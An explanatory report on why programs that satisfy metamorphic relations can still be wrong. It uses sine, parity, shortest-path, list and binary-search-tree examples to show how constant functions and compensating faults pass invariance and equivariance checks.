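# Why satisfying metamorphic relations does not establish correct behaviour

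## What a metamorphic relation says, and what follows from a pass

Metamorphic testing tests software by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs with one another, instead of comparing each output with a known correct answer. A tester runs the program on an input, alters that input in a chosen way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related in the way the task requires. Chen, Cheung and Yiu named the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). Segura, Fraser and colleagues note in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (2016) that programmers had already checked numerical code against mathematical identities. Metamorphic testing extended this idea to any relationship between outputs, including inequalities.

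Metamorphic testing has a good record of finding faults. In their review, *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) report that one simple relation exposed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used C compilers. But a method can be very good at finding faults and still give little reason to call a program correct when it finds none.

### The oracle problem

The *intended function*, f, is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the user wants the program under test, P, to compute. A *test oracle* is any means of deciding whether a program's behaviour on a test is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing and Its Applications*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2004) describe it as the mechanism that decides whether P(t) = f(t) for a test input t.

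Many programs have no practical oracle. One could check a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network by listing every path and comparing lengths, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points. Compilers are similarly hard to check because someone would have to decide whether the machine code is equivalent to the source code. For face recognition, according to Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) in *Datamorphic Testing*, engineers cannot refine a requirement such as identifying the person in a picture into the detail they need for checking results. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use the term "test oracle problem" for the general challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour on a given input.

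Testers have long worked around the problem by choosing inputs whose correct outputs they already know. For example, the sine of 90 degrees is 1. Such a *reference value* is a correct output for a particular input, known independently of the program under test. It serves as an oracle only for that input.

### From an input relation to an output relation

A *metamorphic relation* is a property of the intended function that links two or more inputs and their outputs. Most take the form of an implication: if the inputs stand in one stated relationship, the outputs must stand in another. Zhu and colleagues write this as V ⇒ R, where V is a condition on the inputs and R a condition on the inputs and outputs together. For the sine function, with angles in radians, Segura and colleagues give the example

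x₂ = π − x₁ ⇒ sin x₁ = sin x₂

which in degrees reads sin x = sin(180 − x).

*Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) uses the version in degrees to show how a test runs. Suppose that a program for the sine function returns 0.8415 for an input of 57.3 degrees. That angle is the *source input*, the input the test starts from, and a tester without an oracle cannot easily tell whether 0.8415 is right. The tester subtracts the angle from 180 to get the *follow-up input*, 122.7 degrees, and runs the program on that as well. The two angles have the same sine, so if the program returns 0.8402 for the second, the tester can conclude that it is faulty without knowing the correct sine of either angle.

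The tester also doesn't yet know which output is wrong. A violation shows only that at least one of the runs involved the fault, a limitation Chen and colleagues regard as intrinsic to the method. In the sine example, the tester can check with a pocket calculator. The sine of 57.3 degrees is 0.8415 to four places, so the error must be in the follow-up output. The test result would have been the same if the two outputs had been swapped. Because floating-point arithmetic involves rounding, testers in practice treat outputs as equal if they match within a small tolerance.

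The sine relation is an *invariance relation*, which requires the output to stay the same when the input is transformed. An *equivariance relation* requires the output to change in a stated way, as in sin(−x) = −sin x. Other relations are inequalities. For example, adding a keyword to a search query should not increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, which satisfies the relation.

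In some relations the follow-up input depends on the source output. For example, if a program's shortest path from a to b runs through c, then the shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the distance from a to b. The tester cannot choose c until the program has produced a path. The condition V then involves an output as well as inputs, but the implication has the same form. The requirement that a sine lie between −1 and 1 is not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns one input at a time.

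### Why a violation refutes and a pass does not confirm

A valid relation is true of f. If P computes f, the relation must be true of P as well:

P is correct ⇒ P satisfies the relation

The method relies entirely on the contrapositive, that if P violates the relation, P is not correct. Inferring that P is correct because it satisfies the relation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

A program that returns half the sine gives 0.4208 for both 57.3 and 122.7 degrees, so it passes. It also passes for every other angle, although its output is wrong wherever the sine is not zero. A program that returns the same constant for all inputs passes too.

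Under an invariance relation, the correct outputs for the two inputs are equal, so a program that got one right and the other wrong would return different values and fail. A pass on a single pair therefore shows that the outputs are either both right or both wrong and equal. The test alone cannot distinguish these cases, but one independently known reference value can. For example, a tester who already knows that the sine of 57.3 degrees is 0.8415, and sees the program return that value for both 57.3 and 122.7 degrees, can conclude that the program is right at 122.7 degrees as well.

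Passing an inequality relation rules out fewer wrong outputs than passing an equality does. If a search engine counts the results for the longer query correctly but reports twice the true count for the shorter one, it still satisfies the keyword relation, which requires only that the longer query return no more results than the shorter one.

The originators of the method knew about this limit. In 1998 Chen and colleagues discussed an older technique, the program checker, a second program that verifies the first one's output. They wrote that an output the checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but that acceptance "does not guarantee its correctness". In the 2004 paper with the sine example, Chen and colleagues observed that a metamorphic relation, being a necessary property, "may not be sufficient for program correctness". In the same year Zhou and colleagues wrote more bluntly that metamorphic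 testing alone "is not enough to establish confidence" that a program meets its specification, and they advised testers to combine it with other methods, such as tests on inputs with known answers.

Chen and colleagues' remark that insufficiency is a limitation of all testing methods is only partly right. Ordinary testing with an oracle falls short because nobody can run every input; a program that agreed with f on every input would be correct. But a tester who checked the sine relation on every angle would still have no reason to reject the half-sine program.

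An experiment described in that paper shows how a faulty program can pass both kinds of check. The experimenters ran a faulty sine program on 0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2, whose sines are well known, and all five outputs were correct. They then used each input as the source input for ten metamorphic relations, making 50 checks. Going by the failure rates in the paper, the program passed 25 and failed 25. One relation, an identity in three angles, failed at all five inputs. Two others, sin x = sin(x + 2π) and sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, held at all five.

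The relation from the 57.3-degree example failed at two of the five inputs, so the relations as a group caught a fault that five reference values had missed. It could hardly have failed at π/2, because π − π/2 is π/2 and the test compares an output with itself. A tester who had picked only the two relations that held would have seen no sign of the fault. This one faulty program shows that the choice of relations and source inputs can decide whether a wrong program passes, but not how often this happens.

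### Three gaps between a pass and a correct program

Concluding from "the program passed" that "the program does what the user wants" requires three separate inferences. They fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

Chen and colleagues warn in their review that a program may not satisfy a relation for all inputs, even when no test has violated it. The 1998 report gives an example of a fault that testing can fail to reveal. A program searches a sorted list by repeated halving, but skips one element too many whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 at position 6, but it fails to return the right position for either neighbour, 18 or 40.

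Faults in numerical programs can go undetected for longer. Chen and colleagues describe a program that computes the temperatures across an insulated rectangular plate. The experimenters replaced one variable in one condition to create a *mutant*, a copy of a program with a small deliberate fault. Researchers use mutants to measure what tests detect, and a test that exposes the fault *kills* the mutant.

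On 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 grids, this mutant produced exactly the same outputs as the correct program, and on a 15 × 15 grid it came fairly close. Inputs with equal or symmetric edge temperatures, where the tester knows roughly what the answer must look like, also failed to kill it. A relation about refining the grid killed it. This relation requires that the temperature computed at a point on a coarse grid not fall between the temperatures computed there on two successively finer grids. The experimenters checked nine points on five nested grids and found a violation. More or better inputs narrow the gap between satisfying a relation on the tested inputs and satisfying it on all inputs, and for some programs a proof closes it.

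A relation as written can also differ from what the user meant. Chen and colleagues report a case from testing k-nearest neighbours, a classification algorithm that labels an item according to the labels of the known items most similar to it. Users said they expected the order of the class labels not to affect the result. The algorithm does not have that property, so the program violated the relation even though it followed the algorithm faithfully. Whether this counts as a fault depends on whose intention defines f. Software engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether a program meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, checking whether it meets the user's needs, and a relation derived for one purpose can be wrong for the other.

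Relations also hold only under certain conditions, which a writer can overlook. Swapping the two endpoints leaves the length of a shortest path unchanged in an undirected graph, but Chen and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that this test does not apply to a directed graph, such as a map of one-way streets. Zhu and colleagues propose that a face recognition program should identify the same person after glasses are added to the photograph, but note that this transformation does not apply at an automated passport gate, where travellers must take their glasses off.

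Automatically generated relations still need human judgement. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to have ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, produce relations for the parking module of a self-driving car. The relations varied in quality, and people had to check which were valid. An invalid relation produces false alarms because the intended function itself violates it, so a correct program fails the test. Correcting the relation fixes this problem, which is different from that of a wrong program passing.

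Suppose neither of these gaps exists, so the relation is exactly what the user meant and the program satisfies it on every possible input. The program may still be incorrect, and further testing of the relation cannot show whether it is, because no untested input remains. The report is mainly about this gap from here on.

A metamorphic relation is usually a *partial specification*, meaning that more than one function satisfies it. Write S(R) for the set of all functions that satisfy a relation R. The intended function f belongs to S(R) because the relation is valid. If the program P satisfies R on all inputs, it belongs to S(R) too, but it could still differ from f unless f is the only member of the set.

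A function that returns half the sine of x also satisfies sin x = sin(180 − x). A tester can rule it out by adding a second relation, such as sin²x + sin²(90 − x) = 1, because its two squares add up to a quarter. But the negative of the sine function satisfies both relations on every input. It is wrong wherever the sine is not zero, and a tester can detect this by checking one reference value, the sine of 90 degrees.

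It is less clear how far such additions can go in general. Chen and colleagues say that collecting every metamorphic relation of a function is almost impossible, and that even a complete collection "might still not be equivalent to a test oracle", because the relations are necessary properties but not sufficient ones. This is a reason for caution about any given set, but particular sets, perhaps with a few reference values added, could still rule out every function except the intended one.

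## Constant functions and other wrong functions that pass invariance checks

The number of functions that satisfy an invariance relation depends on how the transformation groups the inputs and on how many different outputs the program can return.

*GenMorph* (2023), which presents a technique for automatically generating metamorphic relations, gives the example x² = (−x)². This relation requires a squaring program to return the same output for 5 and −5. A program that returns the absolute value of x would pass this check on every pair of inputs. So would one that returns x⁴, or one that always returns 7.

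### Counting the functions that pass

The relation is f(x) = f(T(x)), where T transforms the source input into the follow-up input. An *orbit* is a set of inputs that can be reached from one another by applying the transformations in use, forwards or backwards. In the squaring example, 5 and −5 form one orbit, and 0 forms an orbit by itself.

A program satisfies the relation on all inputs exactly when it returns the same output for all inputs in the same orbit. If it satisfies the relation, applying T never changes the output, and a chain of such steps connects any two inputs in the same orbit, so their outputs are equal. Conversely, x and T(x) are always in the same orbit, so a program that is constant on each orbit satisfies the relation.

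The relation does not constrain how outputs in different orbits compare, so one can construct a passing function by choosing an output for each orbit independently. With k orbits and m possible outputs, exactly m^k functions pass, out of m^n in total, where n is the number of inputs.

Suppose a program takes a whole number x from 0 to 7 and reports whether the sum 0 + 1 + … + x is even or odd. It can also return "error", though a correct program never does so for these inputs. The sums are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28, so the correct output is "even" for x = 0, 3, 4 and 7 and "odd" for x = 1, 2, 5 and 6. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 functions from these eight inputs to the three outputs, and only one is correct.

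The transformation T(x) = 7 − x pairs 0 with 7, 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. The correct outputs agree within each pair, so the invariance relation is valid, but 3⁴ = 81 functions satisfy it. A second valid relation uses the transformation x + 4 mod 8, which adds 4 and wraps around to 0 after 7. Alternating the two transformations takes 0 to 7, 7 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 0. The other four inputs form a similar loop.

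| Relations checked on every input | Orbits | Functions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6,561 |
| f(x) = f(7 − x) | 4 | 81 |
| f(x) = f(x + 4 mod 8) | 4 | 81 |
| Both | 2 | 9 |

Three of the last nine functions are constants: always "even", always "odd" and always "error". The other six return one output on {0, 3, 4, 7} and a different one on {1, 2, 5, 6}. Of the eight wrong functions, four are right for half the inputs. The other four, including the one that swaps "even" and "odd", are wrong for every input.

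The two relations exclude more than 99.8 per cent of the functions, but this is not the probability that they would catch a faulty program, because programmers do not choose functions at random. Swapping two labels or returning a default value is much more common than the mistakes that would produce most of the 6,552 functions that fail.

These counts also assume that the tester checks every input. If the tester uses the first relation with only 0 and 1 as source inputs, the test connects 0 with 7 and 1 with 6 but leaves the other four inputs unconnected. There are then six groups, so 3⁶ = 729 functions pass. Adding 7 as a source input would not reduce that number, since the test would compare 7 with 0 again.

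### Why adding invariance relations cannot exclude constants

If the intended function f is not constant, at least m² functions pass, where m is the number of possible outputs. Every valid invariance relation is true of f, so f has a single value on each orbit, even when the tester uses all the transformations together. If all the inputs lay in one orbit, f would be constant, so there are at least two orbits, and a passing function can take any of the m outputs on each.

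By the same reasoning, if f takes r different values, there are at least r orbits and at least m^r passing functions. In the example r is 2 and m is 3, so adding valid invariance relations cannot reduce the number of passing functions below nine. A transformation that connected 0 with 1 would leave only the three constant functions, but the resulting relation would be invalid because the correct program would fail it.

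The fewest functions pass when the transformations connect every pair of inputs that share a correct output. The passing functions are then those of the form g(f(x)), where f is the correct function and g is any function from correct outputs to possible outputs. At best, then, invariance relations establish that certain inputs have the same answer, but not what that answer is or whether two groups of inputs have different answers.

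The sine function reaches this limit with two relations, sin x = sin(180 − x) and sin x = sin(x + 360), with angles in degrees. Two angles have the same sine only if some chain of these two transformations connects them, so any other valid invariance relation for the sine follows from these. Each orbit contains exactly one angle from −90 to 90 degrees. A programmer could assign any outputs to the angles in that range, copy each output to the rest of that angle's orbit, and have a program that, like the half-sine program, passes every valid invariance relation.

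A constant function passes every invariance check, because if P(x) = c for every x, then P(T(x)) = c = P(x) for any transformation T. In *About "Metamorphic Testing" (property based tests)*, a Fortran forum thread, a participant criticises metamorphic testing by noting that the relation sin x = sin(π − x) would also hold for a sine program that returned 0 for every x. The participant calls the method "rather questionable", which goes too far, because a violation would still expose a fault. But the example is a sound objection to treating a pass as evidence that the program computes the sine.

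A constant function passes even invalid invariance relations, because its output never changes. This matters if a tester scores programs by the number of relations they satisfy. Automatically generated relations can be invalid, as the attempt with ChatGPT showed. If a list of invariance relations includes invalid ones, a correct program can lose points on them, while a program that always returns the same value gets full marks.

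### Constants under equivariance relations

An equivariance relation has the form f(T(x)) = S(f(x)), where S is the change that the relation requires in the output. (This S is unrelated to the set S(R) in the previous section.) For a program that always returns c, the left side is c and the right side is S(c), so the program passes exactly when S(c) = c, that is, when c is a *fixed point* of S. Under an invariance relation, S leaves every output unchanged, so every constant passes.

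The relation sin(−x) = −sin x requires the output to change sign when the input does. Zero is the only number equal to its own negative, so the only constant function that passes is the one that always returns 0. Many incorrect non-constant functions also pass, including (sin x)/2 and x³.

Zero passes because the transformation leaves the input 0 unchanged. In general, if T(x₀) = x₀ for some input x₀, then f(x₀) = f(T(x₀)) = S(f(x₀)). The correct output for x₀ is then a fixed point of S, and a program that returns this output for every input passes. An equivariance relation can therefore exclude all constants only if its transformation changes every input. An unchanged input can also be useful to a tester. Any program that satisfies the sign relation must return 0 for the input 0, so the tester can require this output without knowing the sine of 0 in advance.

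An equivariance relation can admit as many functions as an invariance relation with the same transformation. Consider a program that reports whether x itself, from 0 to 7, is even or odd, with "error" again as a third possible output. Since x and 7 − x always differ in parity, replacing x by 7 − x must exchange "even" and "odd", and the tester can leave "error" unchanged. A passing function can return any of the three outputs for one input in each pair, and the relation determines the output for the other. The four pairs again allow 81 functions, but only one of these is constant, the function that always returns "error", compared with three under the invariance relation.

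Some of the remaining functions ignore almost as much of the input as a constant does. For example, a program could return "even" for 0 to 3 and "odd" for 4 to 7. Replacing x with 7 − x always moves the input to the other half of the range, so the program passes, although it is wrong for 1, 3, 4 and 6.

The Fortran forum thread contains an example from numerical modelling. A program is meant to solve the differential equation dy/dx = −ky, which describes a quantity y that decays at a rate proportional to its size. Multiplying the initial value by some factor multiplies the whole solution by the same factor. But this would also happen if the program mistakenly solved dy/dx = −kxy. Starting from y₀ at x = 0, the two solutions are

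y₀e^(−kx) and y₀e^(−kx²/2)

Each is y₀ multiplied by an expression that does not contain y₀, so both satisfy the relation. The relation constrains how the solution depends on the initial value, but the mistake is in how the solution depends on x.

When S has no fixed point, no constant passes. Adding an item a to the end of a list xs increases its length by one:

len(xs + [a]) = len(xs) + 1

Appending one element to a list should increase its length by one. A program that returns the same length for every list fails this check, but a program that returns the correct length plus 7 passes, because both lengths are too large by 7 and still differ by one.

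As items are added one at a time to an empty list, the output must increase by one at each step. The programs that pass are therefore exactly those whose output for every list is the correct length plus whatever they return for the empty list. One reference value would be enough to check that starting value.

### Models with only one element

*Algebraic specification*, which describes data types by the equations their operations must satisfy, has an extreme version of the same problem. A *model* of a set of equations is a collection of values, with operations on them, that makes all the equations true. If the collection contains only one value, both sides of any equation must equal that value, so the one-element model satisfies every set of equations.

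*Algebraic Specification* (Srinivas, 1990) illustrates this with rings. A ring is a set, such as the integers, with addition and multiplication that obey certain familiar laws of arithmetic. A set containing only 0, in which 0 + 0 = 0, 0 × 0 = 0 and −0 = 0, also obeys these laws. Excluding it requires adding the condition 0 ≠ 1, which is not an equation.

Zilles (1982), in *A Look at Algebraic Specifications*, describes a similar model for sets of integers. The operations create an empty set, insert or remove an integer, and test whether a set contains a given integer. The smallest model has one integer, 0; one set, the empty set; and one truth value, False. Zilles remarks that it "does not implement our expected notion of sets of integers". Yet an equation stating that a set contains an integer just inserted into it still holds, because "True" and "False" both name the same value.

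Researchers could exclude such models by adding a convention to the equations. Srinivas reports one, with the slogan "no collapse", that excludes one-element models. Another convention lets two expressions have the same value only when the equations imply that they do. The ring laws do not imply that 0 equals 1, so the two remain different in a ring.

This result applies less directly to testing, because a tester usually compares outputs of a fixed type, such as integers or truth values, and the programming language already treats 0 and 1 as different. The equation for the length of a list holds in a one-element model, where 0 and 0 + 1 are the same, but a program that returns 0 for every list fails it. So a set of equations can have a one-element model without any constant program passing it.

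Srinivas describes how specifications can use fixed types in the same way. Suppose the specification defines sets on top of the ordinary truth values, with true and false distinct. The sets {a} and {b} must then be different, because testing whether a is a member returns true for {a} and false for {b}. The fixed type supplies an inequality that the equations could not express. But this works only if some operation maps the new values to values of the fixed type, and a tester can easily write many relations that never use such an operation.

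### A reverse function that does nothing and trees that are always empty

Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, gives two examples of programs that pass plausible-looking checks. The paper is a tutorial on property-based testing, in which a programmer states a general property and a tool checks it on many inputs, usually random ones. The first property concerns a function that reverses a list. Reversing twice should restore the original:

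reverse(reverse xs) = xs

Hughes ran this check on 100 random lists, and the correct list-reversal function passed. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, would also pass, but it would fail an ordinary test that expects [3, 2, 1] for the input [1, 2, 3].

Reversing a list twice should return the original list. This metamorphic relation uses the first output as the follow-up input. Unlike an invariance relation, it rules out constant functions, since a constant function cannot restore two different lists. But any function that undoes itself satisfies it. Of the six ways to rearrange the positions in a three-item list, four undo themselves: leaving everything in place and the three swaps of two positions. Only swapping the first and last positions reverses the list.

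A tester can rule out the identity function with an equivariance relation in which adding an item to the end of the input puts that item at the front of the output. When 1 is added to the end of the list [0], the identity function returns [0, 1], but the relation requires [1, 0]. No constant function passes either, because the relation requires the output to get longer when an item is added.

Hughes's second example is the binary search tree, which stores values under keys, with smaller keys to the left of each branching point and larger keys to the right. Hughes writes a *validity property* for each of the four operations that produce a tree: creating an empty one, inserting a key, deleting a key and combining two trees. Each property checks that the resulting tree's keys are in order. If all four operations always returned the empty tree, every validity property would pass, since an empty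 tree has no keys to be out of order. An insert operation that deleted the key instead would also pass. Hughes also compared several kinds of property on eight faulty versions of the code, and calls validity properties "far from sufficient by themselves".

Each of these validity properties checks the result of a single call, like the requirement that a sine lie between −1 and 1, so they are not metamorphic relations. But the always-empty program can still pass checks that relate several calls. One of Hughes's metamorphic properties requires that inserting two different keys in either order produce trees with the same contents. The program passes because it returns an empty tree both times.

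An implementation in which inserting a key and combining two trees both always return the empty tree would pass the relation that combining the empty tree with a tree t gives t. It violates this relation only when t is not empty. Hughes's test generator builds its random trees by inserting keys into the empty tree, so with this implementation t would always be empty and the test would compare one empty tree with another.

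In these tests, the program behaves as a one-element model whose only tree is the empty tree. Looking up a key exposes the fault because lookup takes a tree and returns a value of a fixed type. If a tester inserts the value 5 under some key, looking up that key should return 5, but a lookup in an empty tree finds nothing. The tester should also look up other keys because, as Hughes points out, an insert operation that discarded the rest of the tree would pass a check on only the newly inserted key.

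Comparing trees can introduce the same weakness. Trees with the same contents can have different shapes, so Hughes often converts them to lists and compares the lists, using a conversion function from the tree implementation itself. If this function always returned an empty list, every such comparison would succeed, whatever the trees contained.

### Relations that exclude degenerate functions

The programming site F# for Fun and Profit describes an imaginary developer, lazy and often malicious, who responds to each new test by writing code just to pass it. A tester can search for degenerate functions by playing this part before running any tests, and then look for a relation that the resulting program would violate.

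In the example with sums from 0 to x, nine functions satisfied both invariance relations. Replacing x by x + 2 mod 8 always moves the input from one orbit to the other, so the correct output changes. Requiring the two outputs to differ excludes the three constant functions and leaves six. A tester could instead require an output of "even" to become "odd", "odd" to become "even", and "error" to stay the same. This equivariance relation leaves three functions, but one of them is the constant "error", because the relation allows "error" to stay the same. Combining the two requirements leaves two functions, the intended one and the one with "even" and "odd" swapped.

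A relation can also require a numeric output to increase. For example, a program might add up the prices of the items in a shopping basket, where every price is positive. Four wrong versions might return, respectively, 0 for every basket, the negative of the correct total, the number of items, and the correct total plus 7.

| Relation | Always 0 | Minus the total | Number of items | Total plus 7 |
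|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the order of the items leaves the output unchanged | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Adding an item does not lower the output | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Adding an item changes the output | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Adding an item raises the output | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Adding an item of price p raises the output by p | fails | fails | fails | passes |

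Requiring the outputs to differ excludes every constant function but allows the output to change in the wrong direction. A strict inequality also fixes the direction, but it still allows the program that counts items and ignores their prices, because the count rises whenever the total does. The last relation, an equivariance relation without a fixed point, excludes the counting program when the tester adds an item whose price is not 1. It cannot detect the extra 7, because the output includes it both before and after the tester adds the item.

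The relations that exclude constants require the tester to know more about the task. Reordering the items leaves the correct total unchanged whatever they cost, but adding an item raises it only if the item is not free. If a shop puts free gifts in its baskets, a correct program will violate both the required difference and the strict inequality unless the tester leaves gifts out of the transformation.

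## Faults that change both outputs in the same way

A constant function passes invariance checks because it ignores its input. A program that reads all of its input and carries out a long calculation can also return wrong answers that satisfy every relation in the test. This happens when a fault changes the source and follow-up outputs in a way that preserves the required relation between them.

Cao, Zhou and Chen (2013), in *On the Correlation between the Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations and Dissimilarities of Test Case Executions*, list three ways in which a faulty program can pass a check that two outputs are equal. Both runs may skip the faulty code. One run may execute it but happen to return the correct output. Or both runs may execute it and return the same wrong output. If this last case occurs for every source input, testing with that relation cannot expose the fault.

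### A shortest-path program that returns the wrong length

Consider a program that should return the length of the shortest path between two towns on a map of two-way roads, all with positive lengths. The map has three towns and three roads:

A–B 3, B–C 4, A–C 9

The shortest path from A to C runs through B and has length 7.

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for this task, extends paths from the starting town one road at a time, adding the length of each new road to the distance already covered. Suppose the programmer takes the maximum of these two lengths instead of their sum. The program then finds the length of the longest road on each path and returns the smallest of these lengths. The longest road on the path from A to C through B has length 4, and the direct road has length 9, so the program returns 4.

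The program now computes a meaningful quantity, the range an electric car would need for the trip if every town had a charging station. It also returns the correct distances from A to B and from B to C, because each of those shortest paths is a single road.

The table gives the outputs for the trip from A to C before and after several changes to the input. The triangle inequality compares three trips on the same map.

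| Relation | Correct program | Faulty program | Faulty program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the endpoints leaves the length unchanged | 7, then 7 | 4, then 4 | passes |
| Renaming the towns leaves the length unchanged | 7, then 7 | 4, then 4 | passes |
| Doubling every road doubles the length | 7, then 14 | 4, then 8 | passes |
| A to C is no longer than A to B plus B to C | 7 ≤ 3 + 4 | 4 ≤ 3 + 4 | passes |
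| Adding a second A–C road, of length 5, does not increase the length | 7, then 5 | 4, then 4 | passes |
| Splitting B–C into 2 + 2 leaves the length unchanged | 7, then 7 | 4, then 3 | fails |
| Splitting A–B into 1.5 + 1.5 leaves the length unchanged | 7, then 7 | 4, then 4 | passes |

The faulty program satisfies the first five relations on every map. A path contains the same roads in either direction and under any names, so its longest road stays the same. Doubling the length of every road doubles the longest road on every path. The triangle inequality holds because joining the best path from A to B to the best path from B to C gives a route from A to C. The longest road on that route is the longer of the two paths' longest roads, which cannot exceed their sum. If the route visits a town twice, removing the detour cannot make its longest road longer. Adding a road leaves all the old paths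 available, so the smallest value cannot rise.

Splitting a road means placing a new town on it, which replaces the road with two shorter ones whose lengths add up to the original length. When B–C is split into 2 + 2, the path through B has roads of length 3, 2 and 2, and the faulty program returns 3 instead of the 4 it returned before the split. Splitting A–B does not expose the fault because B–C, the longest road on the path, still has length 4.

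This map has three pairs of towns and three roads, so a tester could run nine tests by splitting each road in half for each pair. The faulty program would fail three of them. Splitting A–B makes it fail for A to B, and splitting B–C makes it fail for B to C and A to C.

A program that always returns 0 passes every test in the table, including both splits, since doubling leaves 0 unchanged. Checking against a known answer, such as a distance of 3 on a map with a single road of length 3, would expose this program but not the program that returns the length of the longest road, which is also 3 on that map.

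### Errors before and after a correct calculation

Suppose that a program computes the intended function f correctly but then applies a faulty final step h, so that P(x) = h(f(x)). If f satisfies the invariance relation f(T(x)) = f(x), then

P(T(x)) = h(f(T(x))) = h(f(x)) = P(x)

The program passes on every input, whatever h does. For example, a shortest-path program that finds the correct length of 7 and then halves it or adds 1 passes the checks for swapping endpoints, renaming towns and splitting roads. Splitting B–C exposed the program that returns the longest road, but no choice of road to split would expose a fault in the final step.

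An equivariance relation, f(T(x)) = S(f(x)), can catch some of these faults. The program returns h(S(f(x))) for the follow-up input, while the relation requires S(h(f(x))). The program therefore passes exactly when h and S *commute* on the correct outputs, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. Halving commutes with doubling, so the program that halves the length returns 3.5 for the original map and 7 for the doubled one, which satisfies the scaling relation. Adding 1 does not commute with doubling, so the program that adds 1 returns 8 and then 15, but the relation requires 16.

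A fault can also change the input before a correct calculation. If k is the faulty first step, then P(x) = f(k(x)). Suppose that k commutes with the transformation T, so that k(T(x)) = T(k(x)). Then

P(T(x)) = f(k(T(x))) = f(T(k(x))) = f(k(x)) = P(x)

Under an equivariance relation, the same steps end in S(P(x)), so the program passes that relation too. The derivation requires f to satisfy the relation at k(x) as well as at x, because the correct part of the program receives k(x) as its input.

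For example, a program might add 1 to the length of every road as it reads the map. It then works with roads of 4, 5 and 10 and returns 9 for the trip from A to C. Renaming the towns before or after this addition produces the same map, so the program passes the renaming check. It passes the swapping check for the same reason. Splitting B–C exposes the fault because the program adds 1 to each of the two new roads, making each 3 long, and its output rises from 9 to 10. Doubling every road also exposes the fault, because the output rises to 16 when the relation requires 18.

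Commuting is enough for a pass but not necessary, because f can return the same output for two different inputs. Two faults can also compensate for each other. Suppose a program squares every road length as it reads the map, finds the shortest path, and takes the square root of the result. For A to C it adds 9 and 16 to get 25 and returns 5. On the doubled map it adds 36 and 64 to get 100 and returns 10, so it satisfies the scaling relation. Without the square root it would return 25 and 100 and fail the relation.

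The program that returns the longest road is an extreme version of this. If a program raises each length to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, it returns 7 when p is 1, 5 when p is 2 and about 4.02 when p is 10. As p increases, the largest term dominates the sum and the output approaches 4, the longest length. Either the power or the root alone would violate the scaling relation, but together they satisfy it for every p.

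### When the error itself satisfies the relation

When outputs are numbers, one can write any wrong program as P = f + e, where e(x) is the amount by which the output for x is wrong. This gives an exact test for a large class of relations. A relation is *linear and homogeneous* if it requires a weighted sum of outputs to equal zero:

a₁f(x₁) + a₂f(x₂) + … + aₙf(xₙ) = 0

The weights a₁ to aₙ must not depend on the outputs. If P replaces f, the part of the sum that comes from f is zero because the relation is valid. What remains is

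a₁e(x₁) + a₂e(x₂) + … + aₙe(xₙ)

So the program passes exactly when its error satisfies the same relation. The follow-up inputs must not depend on the source output, because otherwise P and f could lead to different ones.

The relations for swapping endpoints, renaming towns, doubling road lengths and splitting roads all have this form. For the trip from A to C, the program that returns the longest road has an error of 4 − 7 = −3. Swapping the endpoints or splitting A–B leaves the error at −3. Doubling the road lengths doubles the error to 8 − 14 = −6, as the scaling relation requires. Splitting B–C changes the error to −4, so the program violates the relation for splitting roads.

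If an error satisfies such a relation, so does any multiple of it. The size of the error therefore does not affect whether the program passes. If two errors each satisfy the relation, so does their sum.

The sine function shows how several relations can share a weakness. Of the ten relations that Chen and colleagues used in their sine experiment, these five are linear and homogeneous:

- sin x = sin(x + 2π)
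- sin x = −sin(x + π)
- sin(−x) = −sin x
- sin x = sin(π − x)
- sin x = −sin(2π − x)

The function sin 3x also satisfies all five. A program that returned sin x + 0.1 sin 3x would therefore pass them at every angle, although at π/2 it would return 0.9 instead of 1. Another of the ten relations, sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, is not linear, and the program would violate it at x = 0, where the squares add to 0.81.

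A faulty program satisfies an inequality only if the error is small enough or has the right sign. The correct distances in the example satisfy the triangle inequality with equality, since 7 = 3 + 4. The faulty program computes the two shorter trips correctly and underestimates the longer one by 3, so it still satisfies the inequality. A program that computed the shorter trips correctly but overestimated the longer one by any amount would violate it.

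### Choosing relations whose two runs differ

A tester who knew the error could choose a relation that it violates, but testers usually don't know what is wrong with a program before they test it. *Case Studies on the Selection of Useful Relations in Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2004) proposed a guideline for choosing relations that detect faults well. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence from a shortest-path program in the paper with the sine experiment. The experimenters made 21 mutants of the program and ran 1,000 random pairs of inputs on each.

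Researchers compared different ways of renumbering the points in a network, none of which changes any distance. An exchange swaps point 0 with one other point, which gives nine relations for ten points numbered 0 to 9. A shift moves every point along by the same number of places, from one to nine, which gives another nine.

Repeated exchanges can produce every renumbering, including the shifts, so a program that satisfies the nine exchange relations on all inputs must also satisfy the nine shift relations. The reverse does not follow, because repeated shifts produce only other shifts. Although the exchange relations are logically stronger as a set, the shift relations revealed failures much more often.

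The results among the shifts were similar. Repeating the one-place shift produces all the others, but the one-place and nine-place shifts revealed the fewest failures. The five-place shift revealed the most, although repeating it only restores the original numbering.

A stronger relation can detect fewer faults because it implies the weaker one when it holds on all inputs, but a test checks it on only a few. Reproducing the five-place shift takes at least 13 exchanges. If a program returns different outputs for the original network and the shifted one, its output must change at one of those 13 steps, which violates an exchange relation. But that step may be between two intermediate networks on which the tester never runs the program.

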